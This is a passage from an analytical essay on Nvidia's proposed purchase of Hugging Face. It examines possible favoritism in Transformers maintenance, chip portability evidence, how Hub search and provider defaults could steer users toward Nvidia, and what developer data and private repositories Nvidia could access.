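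The maintainers have more room to favor Nvidia when they set priorities. They decide which contributions to review first, which chips to test new code on, which number formats to support and which kernels to use by default. They could favor Nvidia without acting in bad faith. If Nvidia gives the team plenty of its newest GPUs, and its chip engineers, now colleagues, answer questions the same day, new code will tend to work on Nvidia hardware first. Nvidia could get a similar result through the budget by not replacing a departing engineer who worked on AMD support. This seems the most plausible version of Hartford's argument, and it doesn't require anyone to give an order.

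His second claim, that ownership changes incentives, is a reasonable prediction. An independent Hugging Face would have lost users by neglecting AMD and gained nothing, whereas Nvidia might sell more chips if Hugging Face did so.

### What rivals and volunteers could do about it

If unhappy users took up Delangue's suggestion and developed their own copy of Transformers, they would have to keep up with one to three new designs a week and persuade others to use their copy.

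Rival chip makers could more easily contribute to the original. AMD's engineers, like anyone else, can submit kernels and fixes to Transformers, though Hugging Face's maintainers decide whether to accept them. Chip makers have more freedom in the software underneath Transformers. Meta and AMD put their improvements into PyTorch, ROCm and Triton (a language for writing kernels), none of which Nvidia would acquire by buying Hugging Face. Much of the work that makes a model fast happens at this level, so controlling Transformers would give Nvidia less power over how fast models run on AMD's chips than Hartford suggests with the word "gatekeeper."

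Hugging Face also maintains Optimum, a family of add-on libraries that adapt models to particular hardware, including Intel's chips, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs. This work shows that Hugging Face has been willing to spend effort on chips with fewer users. But because the Optimum libraries are separate from Transformers, a model design that works in Transformers may need further work before it runs through one of them. Nvidia could let that work slow down without changing Transformers.

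The other reassurance comes from llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program that runs compressed models on personal computers with almost any make of chip. Its founder, Georgi Gerganov, and his team joined Hugging Face in February 2026, and Hugging Face promised them full autonomy over the project's technical direction. Willison (2026), an independent developer, was optimistic about the move because he thought Hugging Face had been a good steward of Transformers.

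After the Nvidia announcement, Gerganov wrote on X that llama.cpp would stay hardware-agnostic and that development for every type of chip would continue as usual. He also welcomed Nvidia's help and said its engineers had contributed code for more than a year. His assurance matters because he runs the project, and volunteers could follow him elsewhere if he left. But Hugging Face made its promise of autonomy when it was independent, and Nvidia doesn't appear to have repeated it.

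Llama.cpp would come to depend more on Transformers even if it stayed autonomous. According to the announcement that Willison quotes, one aim of joining Hugging Face was "single-click" integration between the two, which should let new model designs move from Transformers to llama.cpp with little work. The more llama.cpp relies on this integration, the more a delay in Transformers would delay it too.

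### How well AI software moves between chips

The harm neglect could do depends on how hard it is to move software to another chip. AMD's customers need Hugging Face's help if the move takes a large team several months, but not if one programmer can do it in a weekend, because somebody else will then do it.

In 2023, moving AI software from Nvidia's chips to others looked very difficult. *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) tested about 65 functions from each of three AI libraries on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a third-generation Google TPU, using the libraries' own tests. Among the PyTorch functions, 44 percent failed partly or completely on the TPU, compared with 8 percent on the GPU. The most popular functions did no better than the obscure ones. Of the PyTorch functions that could be timed on both chips, 81 percent ran more than ten times slower on the TPU.

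JAX gave the opposite result. Only 3 percent of its functions failed on the TPU, and 92 percent ran faster there than on the GPU. Google developed JAX with its own chips in mind, and Mince and colleagues call this a "first class citizen" effect. It is a useful precedent for the Nvidia question because Google's engineers naturally built for the hardware they had, and the resulting library suited Google's chips without any sabotage.

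The figures are dated, because the study used a 2022 version of PyTorch and chips that were already old. It also tested functions one at a time, and a slow function matters little if a model rarely uses it. Google and Amazon have since worked on running ordinary PyTorch code on their chips, but nobody appears to have repeated the study on current TPUs or on Trainium, so it is unclear how far the problem has shrunk.

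Much newer evidence for AMD is far more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues, who work at Meta and AMD, reported in October 2026 that Meta trains recommendation models on tens of thousands of AMD's MI350X GPUs. Across a representative set of models, the average speed was 101 percent of that on Nvidia's B200. Reaching that speed took a lot of engineering. Tuning made training up to 1.5 times faster than a direct port of the Nvidia version. AMD's library for passing data between GPUs was initially half as fast as Nvidia's, and engineers brought it to within 10 to 15 percent of Nvidia's speed.

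Three things limit how far the result generalizes. AMD employees helped write the paper. Meta ran both chips below their makers' rated power, and it held the B200 to a lower limit (750 watts, against 1,000 for the MI350X) so that air could cool it. Recommendation models also differ from the language models that dominate discussion of the Hub. Language models are more uniform, which should make them easier to move between chips. Meta says it has trained them on clusters of more than 2,000 MI350X GPUs, but it has not yet published a detailed comparison.

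Still, people who download models at home can't afford a team of specialists the way Meta could. The more important finding for them may be that AI agents now do much of the porting. At Meta, agents compile the translated code, read the error messages and apply fixes until it works, and they can write substitutes for missing CUDA libraries. Zhang and colleagues say this has fundamentally lowered the cost of switching from Nvidia to AMD.

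The agents do worse on chips with immature software. *KernelGenBench* (2026) tested AI-written kernels on several platforms, including chips from the Chinese companies Moore Threads and Iluvatar. On Iluvatar's chips, at least 10 of 110 operations ran into unsupported software features, and the compiler sometimes hung or crashed. A better AI model would not fully solve this, because the platform causes some of the failures. Even on an Nvidia A100, the tested systems used 1.45 million to 6.25 million word fragments per working kernel. A company can afford that, but it is a noticeable expense for a volunteer with dozens of kernels to write.

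Another approach is to avoid chip makers' own software. *Meganeura* (2026) runs and trains models through Vulkan, a graphics interface that works on GPUs from many makers, and through Apple's equivalent, Metal. On both AMD devices in the test, it was nearly as fast as PyTorch on AMD's ROCm software, or faster, on most workloads. This suggests that AMD users have an alternative if official support declines, but it doesn't show that they get Nvidia's speed, because the comparison was with ROCm and not with an Nvidia GPU.

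Together, the 2026 results are a reason to worry less about AMD, whose GPUs resemble Nvidia's and whose software is now fairly mature. Late support could still hurt AMD, because even easy porting takes time. The results provide little evidence about TPUs and Trainium.

### Telling favoritism from ordinary demand

Before Nvidia confirmed the purchase, TechRepublic's *Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face Bet* (2026) advised companies to watch for changes in Hugging Face's support for competing chips. It reported no such changes. Any later changes will be hard to interpret, because Nvidia has the most users and a fair-minded maintainer with limited time would support its chips first.

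The most useful measure is the delay between a model's release and working support on each chip. An observer could record when the model first gives correct answers through Transformers on an AMD GPU, and when it first reaches, say, 80 percent of the speed it achieves on the same GPU a year later. Comparing each chip with its own later performance separates software support from differences in hardware speed. Nobody appears to have published such delays, but outsiders could assemble much of the record. Hugging Face's code history is public and, according to its *🤗 Kernels*, each kernel's page lists the accelerators it supports. Outsiders would need to start before the sale closes, because delays measured in 2028 will be hard to interpret without figures from 2026.

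Suppose the typical delay for AMD rose from 10 days before the sale to 60 afterwards, while Nvidia's stayed at zero. Favoritism could explain the change, but AMD might also have lost users or cut its own engineering team. Apple's chips would make a helpful comparison. They have their own kernels in Hugging Face's system, but Nvidia has less to gain from delaying them because Apple doesn't compete with it for data center sales. If the delay for Apple's chips also rose from 10 days to 60, Hugging Face was probably short of engineers. If it stayed at 10, favoritism would be a more serious possibility.

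How Hugging Face treats outside contributions would be stronger evidence of favoritism. Low demand can explain why its staff did not write an AMD kernel, but it would be a poor explanation for leaving a finished one from AMD's engineers unreviewed for four months. The maintainers could fairly answer that they would have to test and maintain the code for years, but that would be less convincing if they merged similar code from Nvidia's engineers within a week.

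Early access would be the hardest kind of favoritism to detect. If Nvidia's engineers saw a new model's design three weeks before release and AMD's did not, support for Nvidia's chips would be ready first even if the maintainers reviewed every contribution in the order it arrived. Nvidia may get early notice from the model's maker anyway, since the maker probably trained the model on Nvidia's chips and wants it to run well on them. To distinguish this from favoritism by Hugging Face, an outsider would need to know when each chip maker received the code and from whom. Hugging Face could publish that information after each release.

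## How the Hub could steer users toward Nvidia's products

Model software affects how well a chip runs a model, while the Hub can influence which model and chip people choose. Suppose a developer at a small company needs a speech-recognition model for customer calls. She searches the Hub, tries a model on its page and then pays someone to run it. At each step, Hugging Face sets a default or decides which options to offer.

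### Finding a model

A user's search starts on Hugging Face's *Models* page, which listed 2,977,069 models, sorted by "Trending", in one snapshot. Only about 500 of these, or roughly one in 6,000, are Nvidia's, so having them on the Hub does little for Nvidia unless people come across them.

Hugging Face doesn't appear to publish the formula for Trending. When someone asked about it on the company's forum, in *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, the only reply was a guess that it was "probably not publicized". A dataset published by LukeNeumann (2024) ranked third among video datasets with about 700 downloads, but two days later it had dropped to the third or fourth page despite having more than 2,000. Another publisher answered that a dataset with over 4,000 downloads in a month had never trended, and guessed that likes count too. Hugging Face may have a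 good reason for secrecy, since publishers would try to game a known formula. But if Nvidia's models rose ten places after the sale, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the formula had changed or the release was popular.

Changes to search are also routine. Hugging Face's *Changelog* announces a new main search box and says results will match better "in the coming weeks". An earlier page lists two filters added in 2026. One, "Base only", hides every model made by modifying another. Hartford makes most versions of Dolphin that way, so if Hugging Face turned this filter on by default, Dolphin would largely disappear from the standard list, though anyone could still download it. The other filter shows only models that fit a particular GPU, processor or Apple chip. Hugging Face decides which chips to include and how to calculate whether a model fits.

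Default order matters most to small publishers. In the forum post *Trending*, a user complained that Hugging Face now sorted the Hub's small applications by Trending instead of by latest update. Under the old order, the user's new applications had repeatedly appeared near the top. The user also tried eight trending applications and found that about six didn't work.

Nvidia gives its models away but tunes them for its own GPUs, so a company that builds a product on one has a reason to buy Nvidia hardware. Nvidia also offers NeMo Switchyard, a free library that picks a model for each step of an AI agent's work (Patience, 2026, *Who Decides Which Model Runs?*). Nvidia announced it in August together with a new open model, and Patience thinks the library is more strategically important than the model. If Hugging Face built Switchyard into its own tools, Nvidia could influence which models software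 calls as well as which ones people see.

### Trying it on the model page

Many model pages have a box where visitors can try the model. Outside companies called inference providers run most of the larger models offered this way. According to Hugging Face's *How to be registered as an inference provider on the Hub?*, the box uses the provider that handled the most requests through Hugging Face in the past seven days, unless the visitor has set a different order. If requests from the box count toward that total, this rule can help the leading provider stay first. A provider could then reach first place by offering a week of free use and stay there after the offer ended.

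The page also has a "Deploy" menu that leads to other companies' clouds. Hugging Face's *Microsoft Azure documentation* explains how to reach Microsoft's cloud from this menu, and its *Deploying on AWS documentation* covers Amazon's cloud, including Amazon's Inferentia and Trainium chips. Documentation can also steer users, because many developers copy the first example they find.

These menus have included Nvidia services before. In 2024 Nvidia announced an inference service that developers could reach from "Deploy", alongside a training service already available from "Train". Hugging Face later dropped both. Hugging Face's *Easily Train Models with H100 GPUs on NVIDIA DGX Cloud* dates the end of the training service to April 2025. Simon, in *Nvidia DGX Cloud Training service and Nvidia NIM API (serverless) deprecation*, gave no reason and recommended Hugging Face's Inference Providers service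 to users of Nvidia's inference service. An independent Hugging Face could drop an Nvidia product when it wanted to, but it might find that harder as Nvidia's subsidiary.

### Choosing a company to run it

A developer who doesn't want to manage a machine can send requests through Hugging Face's Inference Providers service. The page *Inference Providers* lists 17 outside companies plus Hugging Face's own service. Two of the companies, Cerebras and Groq, design their own chips, although Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025. The page shows which tasks each company handles but not which chips it uses.

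By default, Hugging Face picks the available provider that generates the most word fragments per second. Developers can add a short suffix to the model's name to select the cheapest provider, follow their own order of preference or choose a particular company.

Changing how the Hub picks a provider by default could shift a lot of business. Suppose one provider runs a model on Cerebras chips at 1,500 tokens a second and charges 90 cents per million tokens, while another runs it on Nvidia GPUs at 150 tokens a second and charges 60 cents. The current default is the fastest provider, so the first would get every request from users who haven't made a choice. If Hugging Face made "cheapest" the default, the second would get them all. Many users would welcome the lower price, so it would be hard to prove that Hugging Face had made the change to help Nvidia.

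The current default, which picks the fastest provider, may well favor Nvidia's rivals, since Cerebras competes on speed. But Hugging Face has changed the default at least twice. Its Python software sent requests to Hugging Face's own service until a release described in *Introducing LoRAs with fal.ai and Replicate providers* made the choice automatic. An older version of Hugging Face's *Inference Providers* explains that "automatic" then meant the first available company in the user's own order of preference. Hugging Face deserves credit for giving up a default that favored its own service, but users had no say in these changes.

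Hugging Face doesn't explain in this documentation how it measures speed. The result could depend on the length of the test prompt, the time of day, the location of the test machine and the number format each provider uses.

Hugging Face must enable each provider on its servers before the provider can be listed, and the provider must pay for a business account. Hugging Face then tests each model every six hours and temporarily removes a provider that fails. A text model, for instance, must begin answering within five seconds. These rules are sensible, but an owner that wanted to hold back a rival could delay its approval. The older list of providers included SambaNova, which makes its own chips, but the current one does not. SambaNova may have left by choice. If a rival chip maker disappeared from the list after the sale, people would suspect Nvidia but would have just as little information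 about the reason.

Hugging Face could also steer users through price. According to *Pricing and Billing*, Hugging Face adds no markup to providers' rates and gives free users 10 cents of credit a month. Users can't spend the credit through their own accounts with providers. Nvidia could afford to offer $5 of credit a month to anyone who used a cloud with Nvidia GPUs.

### Renting a machine

Companies with steady traffic often rent a whole machine through Hugging Face's Inference Endpoints service. Hugging Face's *Pricing* lists 28 GPU configurations for the service, all with Nvidia GPUs. It also lists two configurations with Amazon's Inferentia2 chips and three with Google's TPUs, but none with AMD GPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

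Even the TPU options may no longer be available. Hugging Face (2024) introduced them in an announcement that July, but one of its authors later wrote in the comments that the company had suspended them. Another copy of Hugging Face's *Pricing* does not list them.

Hugging Face's other computing services offer even less choice. Its Jobs service runs customers' programs on rented hardware, and all 22 GPU options listed in Hugging Face's *Pricing and Billing* are Nvidia's. ZeroGPU, which provides free shared computing for applications on the Hub, runs only on Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, according to Hugging Face's *Spaces ZeroGPU*. Developers have to write their applications for "cuda", but AMD's version of PyTorch accepts the same label, so this ties them to Nvidia less than it seems to.

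Free computing on the Hub already heavily favors Nvidia's hardware. A free account gets five minutes a day of ZeroGPU, which runs on Nvidia hardware. Subscribers who exceed their own allowance pay $1 for ten more minutes, so at that price the free allowance is worth up to $15 a month. That is 150 times the free credit for Inference Providers, where users can choose companies with other chips.

Hugging Face made all these choices while it was independent, probably for ordinary reasons. Most developers want Nvidia GPUs, and Hugging Face rents its cloud machines mainly from Amazon and Google, which have mostly offered Nvidia's GPUs and their own chips. But the existing bias makes Huang's promise to "continue" multi-accelerator support weaker than it sounds. These menus don't include AMD now, so Nvidia could keep AMD out without removing anything.

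### Steering that the pledge allows

Each change in the table would favor Nvidia without breaking a sentence of the pledge.

| Step | Current arrangement | A change that would favor Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Trending order, with no published formula | More weight for something Nvidia's models do well on, such as use by large companies |
| Model page | The most-used provider runs the model | A "recommended" label for a provider that uses Nvidia GPUs |
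| Choice of provider | Fastest | A "best overall" score that Hugging Face calculates |
| Free credit | 10 cents a month | More credit for people who use Nvidia-based clouds |
| Rented machines | Nvidia GPUs and a few Amazon and Google chips | Early access and discounts for Nvidia's newest GPUs |

Developers could still choose something else in every case, and some changes, such as a discount on new GPUs, would help them. Axios, Forlini and Kerravala all raised the possibility of this kind of steering.

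### Nvidia's spare cloud capacity

Nvidia also has a financial interest in where paid requests go. *What Hugging Face means for Nvidia* (Nusca, 2026) includes the suggestion that Hugging Face could help Nvidia offload unused cloud capacity from computing deals it has guaranteed. Because Nvidia has promised to pay for those machines whether or not anyone uses them, it gains from almost any paying customer.

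Hudson Labs, a financial research firm, puts Nvidia's commitments under cloud service agreements at $29 billion in July 2026, up from $13.7 billion a year earlier. According to Jon Peddie Research, Nvidia also guarantees up to $3.5 billion of some AI cloud companies' data center lease obligations, so it could lose money if those companies failed to find enough customers. Sweezy (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Disrupts Tech Supply Chain With New GPU Revenue Sharing Model* that Nvidia has begun taking a share of some partners' cloud earnings. If Hugging Face sent requests to one of those partners, Nvidia would earn money from the requests as well as from the original sale of the chips.

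Hugging Face already has a product that could steer users toward Nvidia's hardware. Hugging Face's *Introducing Training Cluster as a Service* describes a collaboration in which customers rent groups of Nvidia GPUs from a network of cloud companies. Nvidia could extend this arrangement to inference by making these companies the default providers.

But the Hub is far too small to solve this problem. Nvidia's $29 billion in cloud commitments is about 190 times Hugging Face's annual revenue. Nvidia has previously said that it rents cloud capacity partly for its own research, so much of that capacity may never be spare. For now, Nvidia has only a modest reason to interfere with routing, though it would have a stronger one if Hugging Face's paid services grew twentyfold.

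### What happened at Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google have both competed with companies listed on their own marketplace or search engine. The economists Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay studied Amazon's own brands, such as Amazon Basics, in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023). They recruited shoppers to install a browser extension that recorded which products appeared in each search and in what position. They then compared Amazon's brands with other products that had similar observable characteristics.

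Amazon's brands ranked higher, with a boost 30 to 60 percent as large as the one sellers got by paying for a sponsored listing. This doesn't prove that Amazon favored its brands on purpose, because Amazon may know things the researchers couldn't see, such as how often customers return a product. The study also didn't measure the effect on sales.

The European Commission's case against Google provides more evidence of how a search result's position affects clicks. In 2017, after analyzing about 1.7 billion searches, the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for putting its own price-comparison service at the top of search results while demoting competing services. The highest-ranked competitor appeared, on average, only on the fourth page. The ten ordinary results on the first page received about 95 percent of all clicks on ordinary results, while the top result on the second page received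 about 1 percent.

The Commission had evidence that moving the same result from first to third place cut its clicks by about half, so a result's position affects its clicks, not just its quality. After Google began favoring its own service, traffic to it rose 45-fold in the United Kingdom and 35-fold in Germany. After particular demotions, some competitors lost 85 percent of their traffic in the United Kingdom and up to 92 percent in Germany. Google fought the decision for seven years and lost its final appeal in 2024.

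### Do developers behave like shoppers?

Developers probably respond less to ranking than shoppers do. Many come to the Hub already knowing which model they want because they read about it in a research paper or a colleague recommended it. Others download a model by name from within a program and never see the search page. An engineer who is about to spend $50,000 on inference will run tests first and can switch providers by changing one word of code.

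Experienced users also work around the defaults. Willison (2023) sorted models by downloads to find the ones easiest to run on his own computer (*All models on Hugging Face, sorted by downloads*). Many companies have a cloud contract or own their chips before they visit the Hub, so a hardware menu can't do much to change which hardware they use.

Kerravala's argument that users would leave a biased Hub depends on their noticing the bias. They do notice some changes quickly. When Hugging Face moved ZeroGPU from Nvidia's H200 to the RTX Pro 6000, which has less memory, people in the forum thread *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 instead of H200 for ZeroGPU* worked out the change before the documentation reflected it.

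They noticed because large models stopped working. A change in ranking is less obvious because it doesn't break anything. LukeNeumann saw that his dataset had fallen several pages, but he had to ask strangers why. Kerravala's argument is therefore convincing for hardware menus, which anyone can read, but much less convincing for Trending or the measurement of provider speed.

The Hub's users may also become less expert. Delangue wants to grow from 18 million users to 100 million, according to Fierce Network, and most of the new users will presumably know less about chips than today's do. Software will also make some of the choices. Hugging Face already invites developers to point their coding agents at Inference Providers, and an agent that follows the documentation will probably keep the default provider unless its user asks for another. For small, routine decisions, the Google evidence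 may therefore be a better guide than the expertise of today's developers suggests.

### What outsiders could measure

Outsiders could test whether Nvidia's models rank higher than their popularity justifies. Anyone can download the Trending list from a public address given in the forum thread *Search "Trending" models in HfApi*. Each day, an observer could match every Nvidia model on the list with other models that do the same task and have similar downloads and likes, then record the difference in rank. If Nvidia's models ranked an average of two places below their matches before the sale and 15 places above them afterwards, Hugging Face would need to explain the change.

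Downloads are an imperfect measure of whether a model deserves its rank, because a higher rank brings more downloads. If Hugging Face boosted an Nvidia model, its downloads would rise and the rank would soon look deserved. A model that climbed 20 places before its downloads and likes increased would therefore be more suspicious than one that climbed afterwards. *Economies of Open Intelligence* comes with weekly download figures for 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025, but checking the order of events would also require rankings and download figures up to the closing date.

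Routing would be easier to check. An observer could send the same request every hour without naming a provider and record which company answered, then send the request to each company by name and time the responses. If Hugging Face kept choosing a provider slower than an available competitor, it would be breaking its published rule. The public lists described in Hugging Face's *Hub API* show which models each provider offers, so the observer could also see when a company with non-Nvidia chips stopped being an option.

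## What Nvidia could learn from developers' activity

Outsiders would have to piece those measurements together from public lists. Hugging Face has far better records, because its servers handle every search and download on the Hub. If the sale closes, Nvidia will own those records.

Several analysts, including Forrester's Chhabra and the firm Gartner, think these records are part of what Nvidia is paying for. Chhabra also expects them to show which model designs are becoming more popular, Axios reports. Sid Nag, founder of the research firm Tekonyx, expects Nvidia to gain direct access to "deployment activity", according to Fierce Network's *Analysts split on whether rumored Nvidia-Hugging Face deal is a good thing*. The essay *After Dodging $27 Billion in Deals, Why Nvidia Must Face Antitrust Head-On* (2026) estimates Nvidia's head start at months, while Chhabra estimated weeks, but nobody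 offers data for either estimate.

Hartford, the critic Forlini interviewed for Fortune, worried about Transformers and regretted that Hugging Face had never found a way for model creators to earn money. He did not mention records of what people download.

Anyone can already see some of this information. Hugging Face alone sees another part, and its customers expect it to keep the rest confidential.

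### What anyone can see

Every public model on the Hub has a page showing its download count, likes and files. Many pages also name the older model that the publisher built it from. This information is enough for serious research. *Open source AI project* (Berkouk and Charles, 2025), for example, describes work at the French data-protection regulator, CNIL, on the family tree of the Hub's models and datasets. Nvidia could already do the same, and probably does.

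Chhabra's point about trending models is weak because the Trending list is public, so Nvidia would gain little there by owning the site. His point about datasets is stronger, because the public can see how often people download a dataset but not which customers download it.

Public download counts are also hard to interpret. A model with 100,000 downloads may have 100,000 users, or a few hundred servers may be downloading it again every time they restart.

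### What only Hugging Face sees

Hugging Face can often tell those cases apart. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, reproduces the relevant clause of its privacy policy in *Automatic Collection of Session, IP, and Device Data*. Under that clause, Hugging Face automatically records data including the date and location of each session, the user's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the device, the browser and "information about your Use of the Services". The last item is broad enough to cover searches and downloads. If the user is logged in, Hugging Face can link all this to their account. Some publishers, including Meta, also require people to give their details when requesting access to a model through the Hub.

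Nvidia could use such records to forecast demand. Suppose a new model design in 2028 needs an unusually large amount of memory, and its page shows 50,000 downloads in the first week. Hugging Face's records might show that 300 companies made 40,000 of them, mostly from rented cloud machines, and that 60 of those companies soon downloaded a compressed version too. Nvidia could conclude that demand for GPUs with more memory is about to rise, and that 60 potential buyers are trying to manage without them. A few weeks' notice would be too short to design a new chip, but Nvidia could put more engineers on kernels for the design and send more of the right GPUs to cloud companies.

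Hugging Face's code libraries also send usage reports, known as telemetry, by default, according to its *Hub Python Library documentation*. Each library has its own policy on what to send. One library, TRL, which developers use to further train existing language models, sends a message each time a user sets up a training run. Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection* lists what the message contains. A company training a Qwen model on AMD's chips might send the following.

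| Item | Example | What a chip maker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model design | Qwen3 | Which designs people are adapting |
| Training method | GRPOTrainer | Which kinds of training need faster kernels |
| Number of parallel processes, usually one per chip | 9–64 | The rough size of the cluster |
| Accelerator type | cuda | Little, because AMD's version of PyTorch accepts the same label |
| GPU model | AMD Instinct MI300X | That somebody is training on a rival's chip |

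The accelerator types also include labels for chips from Intel, Apple and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon, but none for Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

Hugging Face calls these statistics anonymous. TRL doesn't send the names of models or datasets, and it reports a private model design only as "other". But the server also receives the sender's IP address, as with any internet request, and large companies often register their addresses under their own names. Nvidia could in principle discover that a particular bank trains models on dozens of AMD GPUs and send a salesperson to offer it a discount. Hugging Face doesn't say in TRL's documentation whether it stores the address with the statistics. It says it uses the data to decide which features, designs and hardware to support.

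Nvidia has good reason to want sales leads. Portfolio manager Jed Ellerbroek estimated for Axios that about 70 percent of its revenue comes from seven companies, and the Hub's users include many thousands of other companies.

Users can turn off telemetry in all of Hugging Face's libraries by setting HF_HUB_DISABLE_TELEMETRY to 1 on their machine. Setting HF_HUB_OFFLINE to 1 blocks all contact with the Hub, so only models already on the machine will load. Disabling telemetry does not hide downloads, because a server must receive a request before it can send a file. A company can hide its engineers' downloads by keeping its own copies of the models and using HF_ENDPOINT to direct programs to them, as noze explains. Hugging Face would then see one download per model instead of possibly hundreds.

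### What customers keep confidential

Companies pay Hugging Face for private repositories, where they store models and code that only their staff and invited partners can open. Nvidia's competitors are among the customers. TBPN Digest's *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on hitting 10M developers* (2025) names Google and Nvidia as enterprise clients, who pay for user management, security tools and better access to computing. Hugging Face can see how many of an enterprise customer's employees use the Hub and how fast the customer's private storage is growing.

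Records of paid inference may be more useful to a chip maker. When Hugging Face passes a request to an outside provider and bills the customer, it knows who paid, which model they used and which provider ran it. One of those providers is the chip designer Cerebras, so Nvidia as owner could see part of a competitor's sales, customer by customer, while Cerebras could not see Nvidia's in the same way. The amounts billed through Hugging Face are small for now.

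In its *Terms of Service* (2022), Hugging Face promises to use "reasonable and appropriate measures" to keep private repositories confidential, except that it may access or share private information as its privacy policy permits. ConductAtlas found the same promise and exception in the terms in 2026. Under the privacy policy, Hugging Face may look at this information without the customer's consent only for "legitimate interests such as" security or legal compliance. "Such as" leaves room for other reasons, and ConductAtlas records that Hugging Face counts "business operations" as a legitimate interest elsewhere in the policy. A court would be unlikely to interpret that as allowing Hugging Face to read a competitor's code, but the wording is looser than a rival chip maker would want.

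### A rival's code before launch

Suppose AMD plans to launch a GPU in June 2028 and wants popular open-weight models to run well on it from the first day. That January, its engineers create a private repository on the Hub to store converted models and the kernels they are writing for the chip.

Someone with access to the Hub's storage records could guess which number formats AMD's new chip supports from file sizes alone. A model with 70 billion weights takes 37.2 gigabytes in the open MXFP4 format. If AMD's new version takes 28.4 gigabytes, it uses about 3.25 bits per weight, and AMD would probably choose such a format only if the chip could calculate with 3-bit numbers directly. Reading the kernels would reveal much more, such as how much fast memory the chip has, how it groups its threads and which model designs AMD cares about most.

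In March AMD lets engineers at two cloud companies into the repository to test the code. Anyone who can see the access list can tell who AMD's first customers are likely to be. In April AMD privately shows its changes to the Transformers maintainers so they can release support for the chip on launch day. The maintainers, who by then would work for Nvidia, would know the launch date and the chip's main features even if nobody else at Nvidia could open the repository.

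Before June, Nvidia could write faster kernels for the same models, prepare speed comparisons and offer the two cloud companies a discount. AMD's launch would then go much worse, even though its code worked as planned.

Opening AMD's files for this purpose would breach Hugging Face's terms and could well break US trade-secret law. The storage records and the access list have less protection, because the promise of confidentiality covers only "Content", the material a customer posts. The maintainers' knowledge is even harder to control, because Hugging Face reserves the right in its terms to use the "knowledge, skills, experience" and ideas it picks up. AMD could close these gaps with a separate signed agreement, which would override the standard terms, and its partnership with Hugging Face may already include one.

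AMD doesn't have to keep unreleased code on the Hub, and there is no public evidence that it does. It could use its own servers and show Hugging Face nothing until June. Withholding code seems a more likely result of the sale than spying, since companies had similar fears for their confidential plans when Nvidia tried to buy the chip designer Arm. But Hugging Face's maintainers would then start work on the new chip months later. Even if nobody at Nvidia looked at AMD's code, AMD could lose launch-day support because it did not trust Nvidia.

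### What stands in the way

For now, the main protection is that Nvidia and Hugging Face are separate companies. A buyer may examine a company's business before the sale closes, but competition law restricts how much the buyer can learn about its rivals' confidential dealings.

Hugging Face's privacy policy offers little protection after the sale. Hugging Face may share users' personal information with companies that "become part of that group in the event of a change of control", according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Privacy Policy*. Nvidia would become part of the group on the day the sale closed, with no change to the policy needed. Many companies have such a clause. Hugging Face's policy dates from March 2023, long before this sale, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to it by 21 October 2026. Hugging Face also promises in its terms not to sell users' content, but sharing content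 within a corporate group is not normally a sale.

European data-protection law, the GDPR, sets stricter limits. A company must have a legal basis for using personal data for a new purpose, and ConductAtlas notes that this basis must remain valid after a corporate takeover. Using a developer's download history to sell GPUs would be hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's reasons for collecting it. Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. For Nvidia, 4 percent of the revenue from just its last two reported quarters would be about $8.5 billion, though regulators rarely impose fines close to the maximum. Hugging Face should know the rules well, since CNIL chose it in 2023 as one of three companies to receive help with their data-protection duties (Hugging Face, 2023).

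But the GDPR protects data about people, and a chip maker mostly wants to know about companies and totals. A table of how many AMD users downloaded each model design contains no personal data, so Nvidia could use it freely. A list of companies that train on AMD's chips is a harder case because, even if it named no individual, Nvidia would have to compile it from employees' accounts and IP addresses, which are personal data.

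Contract law has a different weakness, which is that Hugging Face can change the contract. Its current terms let it "aggregate, anonymize, or otherwise learn from" data on how people use its services in order to improve those services. A customer could argue that this doesn't cover planning Nvidia's chip production, because that doesn't improve the Hub. However, new terms take effect 10 days after Hugging Face posts them, and users who stay have accepted them. Hugging Face can change its privacy policy in the same way, although ConductAtlas doubts that continued use counts as valid consent under the GDPR.

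Customers would also struggle to get compensation. Hugging Face limits its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, or $50 for a free service. The limit has an exception for deliberate misconduct, which might cover intentional misuse of data. But a customer must sue within a year of the event, and someone whose data helped a salesperson in 2028 might not find out until 2030, if ever.

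A company can also restrict which of its own teams may see data, and regulators sometimes require this, as the European Commission did when Google bought Fitbit. The terms contain only a weak version of this restriction. Employees may see confidential information if they need it to carry out the agreement, but the clause defines this narrowly as information about the terms themselves or from contract negotiations. It doesn't mention downloads, searches or telemetry.

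The pledge does not cover data, and neither Nvidia nor Hugging Face appears to have made any promise about it since. In the securities filing, Nvidia committed to keeping the platform open in line with Hugging Face's "existing practices", according to Artificial Studio (2026), but none of the examples it gave concerns users' records. The US Justice Department may not pursue the issue either. Its inquiry is about whether Nvidia would control a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

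### How much Nvidia knows already

Nvidia could fairly reply that it doesn't need the Hub to understand the market. Downloaded models usually run on its GPUs, as Nolan points out, so it sees much of the demand in its own orders. It also learns from the developers who use its software and has download figures for the models it publishes on the Hub. Jason Andersen of Moor Insights and Strategy guessed, in comments to Fierce Network, that Nvidia already gets most of its downloads and contact with developers there.

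Activity on the Hub also reflects only part of corporate demand. Among companies that build their own AI applications, 27 to 29 percent get models through a hub or marketplace, according to Futurum's *NVIDIA Nears $12.9B Deal for Hugging Face, Escalating AI Ecosystem Strategy*. A bank that buys all its AI from OpenAI, for example, may generate no activity on the Hub.

This is a good reply to Chhabra and Gartner on general trends. Nvidia might spot a popular design a little earlier, but its rivals can follow the same public counts, and a few weeks' lead matters much less to a company that takes years to design a chip.

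The reply is much weaker on information about competitors. Nvidia can't learn from its sales records which companies train on AMD's GPUs, how much a customer spends on Cerebras's chips or what a rival has stored in a private repository. Hugging Face may hold all of this, and a competitor could not buy it or work it out from public pages. If only Nvidia could see it, the Hub would fail the test of equal treatment even if every model were ranked fairly and ran well on every chip.

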